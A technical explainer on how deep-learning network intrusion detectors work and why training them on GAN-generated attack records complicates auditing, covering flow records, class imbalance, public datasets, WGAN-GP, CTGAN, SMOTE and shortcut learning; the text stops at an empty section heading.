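# Explaining and auditing deep-learning intrusion detectors trained with GAN-generated data

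## How a learned intrusion detector works and what an audit asks of it

An intrusion detector monitors a computer or network and raises an alert when the activity looks like an attack. Dorothy Denning proposed the first working design in the mid-1980s, following an earlier paper by James Anderson (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022, *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*). Organisations commonly place a detector at the gateway between their network and the internet. Analysts review the alerts and decide which to act on.

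Older detectors compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns. Most current research studies detectors that learn from data to tell attacks from ordinary traffic, and many of these are deep neural networks. Such a detector gives the analyst a label and a score but no reasons. An audit examines what the detector has learned and whether it will keep working once deployed, using evidence that another person can check.

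### From packets to an alert

Suppose that someone on the internet is guessing passwords on a company's server over SSH, a protocol for remote login. One guess takes two seconds and thirty packets. A flow exporter, a program that watches traffic as it passes a router or gateway, groups the thirty packets because they share the same two addresses, the same two ports and the same transport protocol. This is the usual definition of a flow, according to Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), whose *Network Intrusion Datasets* surveys 89 public datasets. The exporter then writes a single row of data, the flow record. With invented figures, it might look like this:

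| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Source and destination address | 203.0.113.7 to 198.51.100.20 |
| Destination port | 22 (SSH) |
| Protocol | TCP |
| Duration | 2.0 seconds |
| Packets from client, from server | 14, 16 |
| Bytes from client, from server | 1,900, 2,700 |
| Bytes per second | 2,300 |
| Mean gap between packets | 0.069 seconds |
| Label (in training data only) | Brute force |

A flow record omits the contents of the packets, including the guessed password. A detector that reads whole packets has more information, but flow records are popular partly because they suit heavy traffic and encryption does not affect them. The number of fields depends on the exporter. A basic record has about a dozen, while CICFlowMeter, a tool from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, produces around 80, including detailed statistics on packet timing.

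Some of these fields should never be given to the detector. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) drops addresses, ports and timestamps before training, because a model could otherwise learn which machine was the attacker. This leaves 82 numeric features.

The detector rescales these numbers and passes them through layers of simple units. Each layer computes

output = f(W × input + b)

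where W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets and f is a fixed curve that lets the network represent more than weighted sums. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) set out this arithmetic in *Kitsune*, a paper on a detector small enough to run on a router. The last layer yields a score, say 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts W and b over many labelled records until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. The operator, meaning the organisation or person responsible for running the detector, chooses a threshold, and any score above it raises an alert. Zaro puts the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores that a set of benign flows receives, so that about 1% of benign flows should cause a false alarm.

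A signature rule for the same attack might raise an alert when one address opens more than ten connections to port 22 of the same server within a minute. An analyst can read this rule, question the threshold of ten, and work out which of the company's own backup scripts will trigger it. Suricata, an open-source signature-based detector, ran with 13,465 rules in tests by Mirsky and colleagues. That is too many to read at once, but an analyst can understand each rule without the others. Mirsky and colleagues note that signature systems raise far fewer false alarms than anomaly detectors but cannot catch unknown threats.

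The weights of a neural network cannot be read as separate rules. A modest network with 80 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 9,409 weights and offsets, and a score can depend on nearly all of them. A printout of them would contain no entry for "too many connections to port 22", even if the network had learned something very close to that rule.

### Why accuracy hides the rare attacks

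Attacks make up a small share of most traffic, and some kinds of attack are far rarer than others. A training set in which some classes have far fewer records than others suffers from class imbalance. The usual measure of success, accuracy, is the share of all records that the detector labels correctly, and it says very little in this situation. Take 10,000 flows of which 10 are attacks. A detector that never raises an alert is right 9,990 times, so it is 99.9% accurate. Compare it with a detector that catches 8 of the 10 attacks and raises 40 false alarms:

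| Measure | Never alerts | Catches 8, with 40 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.58% |
| Precision on attacks | undefined | 16.7% |
| Recall on attacks | 0% | 80% |
| Macro F1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The useless detector has the higher accuracy. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks (8 out of 48 for the other detector), and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert (8 out of 10). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, and it weights each class equally, no matter how few records the class has. In the example, the F1 score for the benign class is almost 1 for both detectors, but the score for the attack class is 0 for the useless detector and 0.28 for the other.

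Even a detector that looks excellent can have low precision. Goldschmidt and Chudá describe one that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of benign flows. On a network with one attack for every hundred benign flows, it produces 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones. Each false alarm takes an analyst's time, so Mirsky and colleagues report detection at false-positive rates of one in a thousand and zero.

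The imbalance is extreme for several classes of attack. After cleaning CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used public datasets, Zaro has 1,432,904 benign flows, 171,634 from denial-of-service attacks, which overload a machine until it stops responding, 736 from botnets, and 104 from attacks on web applications. Only 11 flows come from Heartbleed, an exploit of a flaw in encryption software, and Zaro excludes them from the experiments because the class is too small to evaluate. An otherwise perfect detector that missed all 104 web-attack flows would lose only about 0.006 percentage points of accuracy, but its macro F1 over the seven classes that Zaro keeps would drop by about 0.14.

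Training on such data does little to teach a network the rare classes, because errors on them barely affect the total error that training minimizes. Goldschmidt and Chudá therefore recommend training on roughly balanced data and testing on data that keep the proportions of real traffic. Many researchers add records to the rare classes with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated records from real ones. In *GMA-SAWGAN-GP* (2026), for example, the brute-force class of CICIDS2017 grows from 5,235 training records to 18,294.

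### The public datasets

Few organisations will publish their network traffic, because it contains private information and nobody can be certain which parts of it are attacks. Most public datasets therefore come from testbeds, where researchers run scripted users and scripted attacks on a network built for the purpose. Four of these datasets recur in the literature on explaining detectors.

| Dataset | Traffic from | Setting | Size | Features |
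|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | Simulated US Air Force base | 148,517 records | 41 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | Australian testbed, commercial traffic generator | 2,540,044 flows | 49 |
| CICIDS2017 | 2017 | Canadian testbed, 25 simulated users | about 3.1 million flows | about 80 |
| Kitsune | 2017–2018 | Surveillance cameras and a small home-device network | nine captures of 0.8 to 6.1 million packets | 115 |

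NSL-KDD is a repaired version of an older dataset, KDD'99. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues found that 78% of the KDD'99 training records were duplicates, which biased models towards the most frequent attacks. They also trained 21 models, and all 21 correctly labelled about 98% of the training records. They removed the duplicates and sampled the remaining records to favour those that fewer models labelled correctly. Every model was right on 1,008,297 of the distinct training records, and they kept only 62,557 of these. The traffic still comes from KDD'99, and they concede that it may not represent real networks well. The mix of benign and attack records is also artificial. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) counts 77,054 benign records out of 148,517, so nearly half the dataset consists of attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá report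 that the field no longer recommends this family of datasets for benchmarking, although many studies still use it.

UNSW-NB15 mixes nine types of attack with background traffic. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021) reports that 87.35% of the data is benign, which is closer to the proportion in ordinary traffic. According to Goldschmidt and Chudá, the dataset's documentation does not describe the vulnerabilities that the attacks exploited or the settings of the attack tools, and later work has found wrong labels and traces of the simulation in the data.

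CICIDS2017 contains network traffic recorded over five working days in July 2017. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's page *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* gives the timetable of the attacks. For instance, one machine tried to guess passwords on a file server from 9:20 to 10:20 on the Tuesday. The labels are based on this timetable and on the addresses and ports, so an error in the timetable or in the flow exporter's clock produces wrong labels. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) lists other faults in the exporter's output: duplicated features, miscalculated features and wrongly identified protocols. Other researchers have since released corrected versions of the dataset, but Goldschmidt and Chudá found that most users still work with the faulty original.

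The Kitsune data differ in kind from the other three datasets. Mirsky and colleagues recorded attacks on a network of eight surveillance cameras, and infected a camera on a second network with Mirai, real malware that recruits household devices into a botnet. They computed 115 statistics each time a packet arrived, so each row describes the recent behaviour of a channel rather than a flow. Their detector trains only on normal traffic. It learns to reproduce that traffic's features, and treats a large error in reproducing a new packet's features as a sign of attack. Results on these data cannot be compared directly with results on flow records, and both networks are very small.

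### What an auditor has to find out

A high macro F1 on one of these datasets shows that the detector separates the classes in that dataset. An auditor also needs to know which features its decisions depend on, whether those features reflect the attack or an artefact, whether the learned rule holds on other traffic, and whether others can check the evidence.

Finding the features that matter is hard because flow features overlap. In the record above, bytes per second is total bytes divided by duration, so a neural network can get the same information from any two of the three. Two networks with identical scores may rely on different features. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), citing Flood and colleagues, lists six recurring flaws in seven popular benchmarks, including this kind of overlap, wrong labels and too little variety. The review links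 these flaws with poor performance in operation.

An artefact is a pattern that comes from how people collected or generated the data rather than from the attack itself. The 1998 military traffic behind NSL-KDD contains a clear example. Every packet carries a time-to-live value, a counter that falls by one at each router. Tavallaee and colleagues relate that in those recordings the values 126 and 253 occurred only in hostile traffic, while most background traffic had 127 and 254. A detector could therefore do well by checking for two numbers that reflect the layout of the testbed, although the 41 features of NSL-KDD leave this field out. A rule like this, which works on the dataset but fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut. No accuracy figure computed on the same recordings would expose it, because the test records contain the same pattern. Someone who knows networks has to look at the rule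 and recognise that it makes no sense.

Testing on other traffic is the most direct check, and the results so far are discouraging. Zaro trained four detectors on the corrected CICIDS2017, then retrained each without one family of attacks and measured how much of that family it caught. The false-alarm target was 1% throughout.

| Detector | Known attacks caught | Left-out families caught |
|---|---|---|
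| Random forest (100 decision trees) | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (300 decision trees) | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer network | 99.9% | 22.8% |

The figures for known attacks are inflated, as Zaro acknowledges, because flows from the same attack session appeared in both the training and the test data. When the test flows came from later in each recording, the convolutional network's detection rate for known attacks fell to 96.2%. A low figure for a left-out family does not by itself show that the detector learned a shortcut, because a sound rule for detecting port scans need not catch web attacks. To find a shortcut, an auditor would want to test the detector on the same attack on a different network, but Zaro's design deliberately keeps the network fixed. The experiment does show that a detector can score almost perfectly on a benchmark and still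 miss three quarters of the attacks from families left out of its training.

All of this depends on evidence that others can inspect. Goldschmidt and Chudá looked at 45 papers on intrusion detection from leading security conferences between 2020 and 2023. Most used data collected specifically for the paper, and their authors mostly did not share it. Even public data can be hard to rebuild. The exporter study tried to regenerate the 49 features of UNSW-NB15 with a tool built on Argus, one of the original exporters, and matched only 33. An audit report should therefore name the dataset version, the exporter, the training-test split and the threshold, and include the code. Zaro publishes the scripts and the results of every run, which makes the figures above unusually easy to check.

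### Explaining one alert and explaining the detector

Explanations used in an audit can be local or global. An analyst investigating an alert needs a local explanation, which covers a single decision, for example that a flow raised an alert mainly because the gaps between its packets were short. An operator deciding whether to install the detector needs a global explanation, which covers the detector's behaviour over all its inputs, for example by listing the conditions under which it reports password guessing. A handful of local explanations cannot safely replace a global one, because they may all miss a shortcut that affects only one rare class.

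Some models are readable by design. A small decision tree applies a short series of tests, such as whether the duration is under three seconds or whether the server sent more than ten packets, and the path through the tests is the reason for the answer. A neural network needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. That method can be wrong about the network, so a post-hoc explanation, unlike a readable model, raises the question of fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches what the detector computes.

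The evidence on flow records for choosing opaque models over readable ones is weaker than the consensus suggests. *A systematic review on the integration of explainable artificial intelligence* (Mohale and Obagbuwa, 2025) gives the standard argument that decision trees and rule lists tend to miss the complicated patterns that neural networks pick up. Neupane and colleagues also judge opaque models with post-hoc explanations the better fit for intrusion detection. But Zaro's tree-based detectors matched the neural networks on known attacks and beat them on new ones. A forest of 100 trees is no easier to read than a network, so this does not show that one small tree would have done as well. In the experiment by Tavallaee and colleagues on the older data, every model labelled the same 98% of the training records correctly, including a single decision tree and naive Bayes, a very simple statistical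 method. Because that benchmark is so easy, it cannot measure how much accuracy an operator would lose by choosing a readable model.

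## How a GAN adds attack records to the training data

A GAN-augmented detector runs like any other learned detector, but some of the attack records in its training set come from a generator instead of captured traffic. *AER-DCWGAN* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents the procedure step by step for NSL-KDD and CICIDS2017. NSL-KDD has two scarce classes of attack. Its 125,973 training records include 995 Remote-to-Local (R2L) attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine, and 52 User-to-Root (U2R) attacks, in which someone with an ordinary account gains administrator rights.

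### The steps

1. Split the real records into training, validation and test sets. Compute the scaling factors and choose the features from the training set alone.
2. Fit the generator on the training set. Wang and colleagues use all classes but show the rare ones more often than their share. Other designs use only the rare class.
3. Sample. Their generator takes 32 random numbers and a class label, such as U2R, and returns one row of feature values (24 of them for NSL-KDD).
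4. Filter. A separate classifier, trained only on real records, labels each synthetic record. Wang and colleagues keep a record if this classifier assigns it the intended class with a confidence above 0.8.
5. Mix the remaining synthetic records with the real training records.
6. Train the detector on the mixture, tune it on the validation set, and measure it on the test set, which contains only real records.

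The filter added little in the experiments. Without it, macro F1 on NSL-KDD fell from 0.763 to 0.752. One likely reason is that the filter depends on a classifier that is weak on the rare class, so it tends to keep records like those the classifier already recognises.

### The original objective and the Wasserstein loss

The generator G turns random numbers z into a record. Its opponent, the discriminator D, takes a record x and outputs the estimated probability that x is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, train both on a single quantity:

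V(G, D) = average of log D(x) over real records + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random inputs

Training alternates between updating D to raise V and updating G to lower it. D raises V by scoring real records near 1 and synthetic records near 0. G lowers V by producing records that D scores as real.

If real records are three times as common as synthetic ones for some combination of feature values, the best possible discriminator outputs 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 there. If the generator matched the real distribution exactly, the best discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere, and V would equal −log 4. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this is the optimum for networks of unlimited capacity. But the discriminator has only 52 real U2R records to compare against, and the proof does not establish how well they represent all the U2R attacks that might occur.

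Training with the original objective often stalls. Early on, D rejects synthetic records with near certainty, so V hardly changes when G changes and provides almost no information about how to improve G. The Wasserstein GAN replaces the probability with a distance between the synthetic and real records. If the synthetic records are heaps of earth and the real records are the shape the earth should take, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move the earth into place, where work is the amount moved times how far it travels. This distance shrinks steadily as the synthetic records get closer to the real ones, even before the two overlap.

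The discriminator, now called a critic, outputs a score C(x) that can be any number. The difference between its average scores for real and synthetic records estimates the distance, but only if the score never changes faster than the records themselves do. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, enforce this limit with a gradient penalty, and the result is known as WGAN-GP. The critic minimises

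average C(synthetic) − average C(real) + λ × average (slope of C at x̂ − 1)²

where x̂ is a random point on the line between a real and a synthetic record, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained 200 randomly chosen pairs of networks on small images. Against a fixed quality score of 5, 147 pairs succeeded only with WGAN-GP, none succeeded only with the original loss, 42 succeeded with both, and 11 with neither. This is good evidence of more stable training on images. Flow records have far fewer columns and contain categories, so the result may not carry over in full.

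### Class labels and mixed columns

A basic GAN offers no control over which kind of record it produces. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) adds this control by feeding the class label to both the generator and the discriminator, so that the discriminator checks whether a record is a realistic example of its class. A researcher can then generate only U2R records, for example. AER-DCWGAN also adds a third network, an encoder, which compresses each real record into 32 numbers. The generator must rebuild the record from these numbers, and the critic scores the numbers, the record and the label together.

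Flow records pose another difficulty because they mix continuous columns, such as duration, with categories, such as protocol. Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues designed CTGAN for such tables in *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (2019). Many continuous columns have several peaks, and a GAN tends to miss some of them. CTGAN therefore fits a set of bell curves to each continuous column and stores each value as the curve it belongs to and its position within that curve. If short flows cluster around 2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, CTGAN stores a duration of 2.5 seconds as the "short" curve and a position of (2.5 − 2)/(4 × 0.5) = 0.25.

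CTGAN changes how often each categorical value appears in training. It picks a categorical column at random, then one of its values with a probability proportional to the logarithm of that value's count. In a dataset containing only the 1,432,904 benign flows and 104 web-attack flows that Zaro counted in CICIDS2017, ordinary sampling would select a web attack about once in 14,000 draws. CTGAN would select one in about a quarter of the draws on the label column, but it would still learn from the same 104 real examples. *A Conditional Tabular GAN-Enhanced Intrusion Detection System for Rare Attacks* (2025) applies this method to networks of connected devices.

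Diffusion models can also generate synthetic records. They start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a plausible record remains. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Network Traffic Generation* (Sivaroopan, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers both GANs and diffusion models.

### Simpler ways to balance the classes

The simplest remedy is to copy the rare records. Class weights have much the same effect. With a weight of 100, an error on one U2R record adds as much to the total training error as 100 errors on normal records. Both methods give the rare class more influence on training, but the network still has only the same 52 distinct examples, which it may memorise.

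SMOTE, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues proposed in *SMOTE* (2002), creates new records by interpolation. It picks a rare record, finds its nearest neighbours within the same class, chooses one at random, and places a new record at a random point on the line between the two (*On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning*, 2018). Because SMOTE ignores the other classes (*Solving the Class Imbalance Problem Using a Counterfactual Method for Data Augmentation*, 2021), a new "attack" can land among benign records.

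Interpolation also breaks the arithmetic that links flow features. With invented figures, the halfway point between two valid records is not itself valid:

| Record | Packets | Bytes | Mean packet length | Bytes ÷ packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real record A | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Real record B | 30 | 9,000 | 300 | 300 |
| SMOTE record, halfway | 20 | 5,000 | 200 | 250 |

Wang and colleagues give a similar reason for preferring GANs: interpolation can distort the relations between protocol, service, duration and the other features. They did not test this claim, because their comparison of detection results leaves out SMOTE, CTGAN and class weights. They did measure fitting times, which were 0.8 seconds for SMOTE, 18.4 minutes for WGAN-GP and 26.7 minutes for AER-DCWGAN. The longer times are acceptable for a job that runs once before deployment, but the extra complexity of a GAN is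 justified only if a detector trained with its records catches more attacks than one trained with SMOTE.

### Where generation goes wrong

*Generative Synthesis of Insurance Datasets* (2019) defines mode collapse as a generator repeatedly producing similar records without variety. A generator for botnet traffic might produce convincing check-ins with the controller but never the spam that the same botnet sends. Xu and colleagues explain that training may not correct this because leaving out a rare category changes the overall distribution so little that the discriminator can hardly detect the gap. CTGAN's discriminator therefore judges ten records at a time, which makes a lack of variety easier to detect.

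A generator can also fail by copying its training data. If it has memorised the 52 real U2R records, its output is copies of them with a little noise, which add little new information. The risk should be greatest for the rarest classes, which most need augmentation. Measuring the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest real training record would check for copying directly. Wang and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that their results cannot rule out memorisation.

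Like SMOTE, GANs can produce impossible combinations of features. No term in the objectives above requires the mean packet length to equal bytes divided by packets. The critic may learn this relation from the data and penalise large deviations, but it does not guarantee that the equation holds. Packet counts may come out as fractions, and a record may combine the UDP protocol with flags that exist only in TCP. Wang and colleagues never convert their synthetic records back into the original units, so they do not report how many are valid. A detector trained on invalid records could learn to treat the errors as a sign of attack.

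Leakage is a fault in the procedure, not the generator. It can occur if a researcher fits the GAN on the whole dataset before splitting off a test set. The generator then learns from test records, and near-copies of them can enter the training data. The detector's score will be too high, and readers can't tell this from the score alone. SMOTE leaks in the same way if it creates a record between a training record and a test record. Wang and colleagues avoid this by fitting every component on the training set alone. Splitting the data first does not, however, remove the overlap between training and test sessions that Zaro acknowledges.

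### What the realism checks can and cannot detect

Gupta, Liu and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* that augmentation assumes synthetic records represent the original distribution. Two checks of this assumption are common.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares real and synthetic records one feature at a time. It is the largest gap, across all possible values of the feature, between the share of real records at or below a value and the share of synthetic records at or below it. If 60% of real flows but 75% of synthetic flows last at most two seconds, the statistic for duration is at least 0.15. A statistic of 0 means the two distributions are identical.

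The statistic is computed for each feature separately, so it cannot detect broken relations between features. Shuffling the byte counts among the rows of a set of real records leaves the same values in every column, so the statistic is 0 for every feature. But record A from the table above might now have 10 packets, 9,000 bytes and a mean packet length of 100.

The second check trains a classifier on synthetic records alone and tests it on real ones. Xu and colleagues call this machine learning efficacy and use it to evaluate CTGAN. If the classifier performs almost as well as one trained on real records, the synthetic records contain the information needed to separate the classes. This check is more demanding because it covers all the features together, but it tests only the relations that the classifier uses. If destination port and duration are enough to identify an attack, the byte counts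 could be unrealistic without affecting the result. A generator that copied its training data would pass both this check and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If the real data contain an artefact of the testbed, reproducing it improves the score.

Wang and colleagues use neither check. They report a similarity ratio instead. To compute it, they multiply each synthetic record by each real record feature by feature, sum the products, average the sums over all pairs, and divide by the same average for pairs of real records. AER-DCWGAN scores 0.914 on NSL-KDD and 0.952 on CICIDS2017, where 1 is ideal. However, the average over all pairs depends only on the mean of each feature, so a generator that returned the average real record every time would score exactly 1 despite total mode collapse. Wang and colleagues warn that the ratio does not establish variety or rule out copying.

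Finding broken relations between features requires a direct check, such as recomputing bytes divided by packets for every synthetic record and counting how often the result differs from the stored value. This check needs records in their original units, which many pipelines never produce. A researcher can also train a classifier to tell synthetic records from real ones and examine which features it uses.

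### How much detection improves

The usual case for augmentation is an improvement in detecting rare attacks. Wang and colleagues compared AER-DCWGAN with WGAN-GP and with AE-WGAN, a Wasserstein GAN that includes an autoencoder, using the same splits and five random seeds for each. Adding their separately reported scores for the same detectors without augmentation gives the following macro F1 figures:

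| Dataset and detector | No augmentation | WGAN-GP | AE-WGAN | AER-DCWGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, convolutional network | 0.642 | 0.687 | 0.736 | 0.763 |
| CICIDS2017, decision tree | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.934 | 0.947 |

On CICIDS2017, plain WGAN-GP scored slightly below no augmentation at all, though the difference is within the variation between seeds. The results for individual classes, which average to the first and last columns above, vary widely:

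| Dataset | Class | Real test records | F1 before | F1 after AER-DCWGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | R2L | 2,199 | 0.501 | 0.823 |
| NSL-KDD | U2R | 37 | 0.124 | 0.204 |
| CICIDS2017 | Web attack | 436 | 0.952 | 0.983 |
| CICIDS2017 | Botnet | 393 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
| CICIDS2017 | Infiltration | 7 | 0.364 | 0.615 |

The R2L result is the most convincing. Recall rose from 34% to 71% on more than two thousand test records, with no loss of precision. For U2R, the detector caught 10 of 37 attacks, up from 6, and about five in six of its U2R alerts were still wrong.

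Most of the improvement on CICIDS2017 comes from one class, Infiltration, in which the attacker works from a machine already compromised inside the network. The class has only seven test records, of which the detector caught two before augmentation and four after. Those two extra detections account for nearly nine tenths of the rise in the twelve-class average from 0.923 to 0.947. Without Infiltration, the average over the other eleven classes rises from 0.974 to 0.977. Repeating the training with five seeds does not solve the small-sample problem, because every run is tested on the same seven records. Wang and colleagues warn that results for such small classes are fragile.

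Other studies report larger gains, usually from weaker starting points. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alauthman, Aslam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues on the botnet class of CICIDS2017. A Wasserstein GAN raised the F1 for that class from 0.60 to 0.90, the original GAN did about as well, and CTGAN helped only modestly. AER-DCWGAN slightly lowered the F1 for the same class, but from a baseline of 0.828. Some of the gain that studies credit to a GAN may therefore reflect how poor the detector was without augmentation. Gupta and colleagues raised the F1 for web attacks in a 2018 dataset from 0.04 to 0.50, but a person also labels selected new records in their system, so the gain cannot be credited entirely to the synthetic records.

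Ioannou and Vassiliou (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for Energy-Aware IoT Intrusion Detection*, compared five GAN variants on about 1.83 million records from BoT-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. They tested the original GAN, a conditional GAN, WGAN-GP, a progressive GAN (whose networks grow during training) and a graph-based GAN (which models links between flows). WGAN-GP performed best. The classifier trained with its records correctly labelled all 45 test records in the rare class, while two classifiers trained with SMOTE correctly labelled 35 and 36. On 250 attacks pooled from five datasets, 246 were correctly labelled with WGAN-GP and 192 with SMOTE. The second comparison is stronger evidence that a GAN can beat SMOTE, because the first rests on a difference of about ten records. Neither shows that the Wasserstein loss was responsible, because Ioannou and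 Vassiliou also added noise, a term that rewards variety and a term that matches features to their WGAN-GP.

The choice of detector can matter more than augmentation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on CICIDS2017, a decision tree trained without synthetic records reached a macro F1 of 0.923. The three neural networks reached 0.895, 0.884 and 0.878 with AER-DCWGAN's synthetic records added. The tree was 13 levels deep, too large to understand at a glance, but an analyst can still trace the tests that led to an alert.

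## Why synthetic records make the detector harder to audit

An auditor who finds a strange rule in a detector can often go back to the captured traffic behind it and check what happened on the network. Synthetic records don't describe actual network events, so the auditor can't check a rule learned from them this way. In a rare class, synthetic records can also outnumber real ones many times over, so they shape most of what the detector learns about that attack. Most experiments on these effects come from medicine, finance and image recognition, so applying their findings to intrusion detectors is an inference.

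### The mixture that the detector learns from

Let r be the real share of an attack class, meaning the fraction of its training records that come from captured traffic. The attacks in the training set then follow the distribution

p_train(x) = r × p_real(x) + (1 − r) × q(x)

where p_real(x) describes how often the feature values x occur in real attacks, and q(x) how often the generator produces them. Training gives every record the same weight, so the error on the attack class splits in the same proportions. With 20 real records and 980 synthetic ones, r is 0.02. A detector that missed every real attack and caught every synthetic one would be right about 98% of the class. When r is this small, the detector mainly learns to separate q from benign traffic.

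This does no harm if q equals p_real, because the mixture is then p_real as well. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, work out what happens when the two differ. Take a well-calibrated detector, one whose scores match the true frequencies, and consider the odds of attack against benign that it assigns to a record x. Adding synthetic records multiplies those odds by

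1 + (synthetic count ÷ real count) × q(x) ÷ p_real(x)

If q equals p_real, the factor is 1 + 49 = 50 for every record, the same as a class weight of 50. If q and p_real differ, the factor varies across kinds of record, and no single weight or threshold can reproduce or undo this.

Hassanat and colleagues tested this by giving each trained model the best possible single correction to its scores. The correction restored the original calibration of models trained with class weights, but on datasets where the classes overlap, it failed to do so for 86% of the models trained with synthetic records. Across 91 oversampling methods, the median gain in F1 over the best simple remedy (no resampling, a class weight or a tuned threshold) was below 0.01. Their main examples are medical records and card fraud, so the figures may not apply to flow records. Still, a class weight might have achieved much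 of the large R2L improvement that Wang and colleagues found with AER-DCWGAN.

### Twenty real attacks and 980 synthetic ones

Suppose, with invented figures, that in 60% of a generator's records the mean packet length disagrees with bytes divided by packets. No real attack and no benign record has this mismatch.

| Training attacks | Number | With the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 20 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 980 | 588 |
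| Total | 1,000 | 588 |

The rule "a mismatch means an attack" catches 58.8% of the training attacks with no false alarms, but it will never catch a real attack. The rule will do equally well on a validation set split off after augmentation. A test set of real records would show that the detector misses attacks, but not why.

The detector will probably learn more than this rule, because the rule does not cover the other 412 training attacks. If the 392 synthetic ones among them resemble real attacks, the detector may also learn a rule that detects real attacks. Even then, the artefact reduces the boost that real attacks get from the synthetic records. Records without the mismatch are 0.4 times as common in q as in p_real, so by the formula above their odds are multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.4 = 20.6. A class weight of 50 would have given real attacks more than twice that boost.

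The bad rule is also easy to overlook because it has no effect on live traffic until a benign flow shows the mismatch, for example because a flow exporter miscalculated a feature. The operator would then see false alarms with no apparent cause on the network.

Image studies provide some evidence that classifiers respond to such differences. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports higher recall on synthetic images than on matched real ones, and finds that simpler boundaries can separate the synthetic classes. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn signals of an image's source instead of the tumour, and that this risk grows with the share of synthetic images.

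*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) describes a dataset in which most real photographs of landbirds show them on land and most of waterbirds show them on water. To break this link, a researcher adds synthetic landbirds on water and synthetic waterbirds on land. A synthetic image with water then probably shows a landbird, while a real one probably shows a waterbird. The paper proves that no choice of synthetic additions to a dataset biased in this way can make the class independent of the combination of background and source (real or synthetic).

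The theorem establishes that the cue exists, but whether a network will use it depends on whether the network can tell the sources apart. In intrusion detection, the cue can be stronger than in the bird example. If a GAN generates only records of the rare attack, every synthetic record is an attack, and its source alone is enough to determine its label.

Qraitem and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a model trains first on synthetic images balanced across all groups and then on real images alone. This improved accuracy by more than 10% over training on the mixture, on a dataset of faces in which 95% of each class belonged to one group. The result fits the mechanism, although finishing on real data may also help for other reasons. An intrusion detector trained this way would need both synthetic benign records and synthetic attacks in the first stage. Otherwise, whether a record was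 synthetic would still indicate its label.

### Records that nobody can trace

With SMOTE, an auditor can trace a synthetic record to two real ones and a random point between them. A GAN's records can't be traced this way, because each one depends on all the generator's weights, which depend in turn on the whole training set, the random seed and when training stopped. An auditor who asks why the detector associates short flows with U2R attacks may end up asking why the generator produced so many short flows. The generator is as hard to interpret as the detector, and an operator who kept only the finished detector cannot answer that question.

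An auditor also cannot check a synthetic record against a real event. If a real record in CICIDS2017 looks mislabelled, the auditor can compare it with the published timetable of attacks or examine the packets. A synthetic U2R record is labelled U2R because someone asked the generator for one. No user gained administrator rights, so the auditor can only check whether the record resembles records of attacks in which a user did.

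A common way to check whether synthetic records belong to their intended class is to find the nearest real training record to each one and see whether that record belongs to the class. This can mislead for interpolated records because, as Hassanat and colleagues point out, the nearest record is often one of the two parents, which belongs to the class by construction. On three clinical datasets, 30, 14 and 19 of the 91 methods passed this check. When they scored the synthetic records against real data withheld from the generator, no method passed on any of the three datasets.

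They apply a strict standard, calling a record invalid if it falls where the majority class is more common. Real minority records failed at about the same rate, so the result does not show that the synthetic records were unrealistic. The comparison shows that checking synthetic records requires real data that the generator never saw. A rare attack class has very little data to spare, since withholding half of 20 records, for example, leaves ten for training.

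Having few real records also limits what an auditor can conclude from a pattern that appears only in synthetic ones. If the mismatch in the example were as common in real attacks as in synthetic ones, the chance that all 20 real records would lack it would be 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million, so the auditor can be sure that the generator exaggerates it. For a pattern found in 5% of synthetic records, the same chance is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. That pattern could be an artefact or a real variant of the attack that the 20 captured examples missed.

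### Unequal real shares

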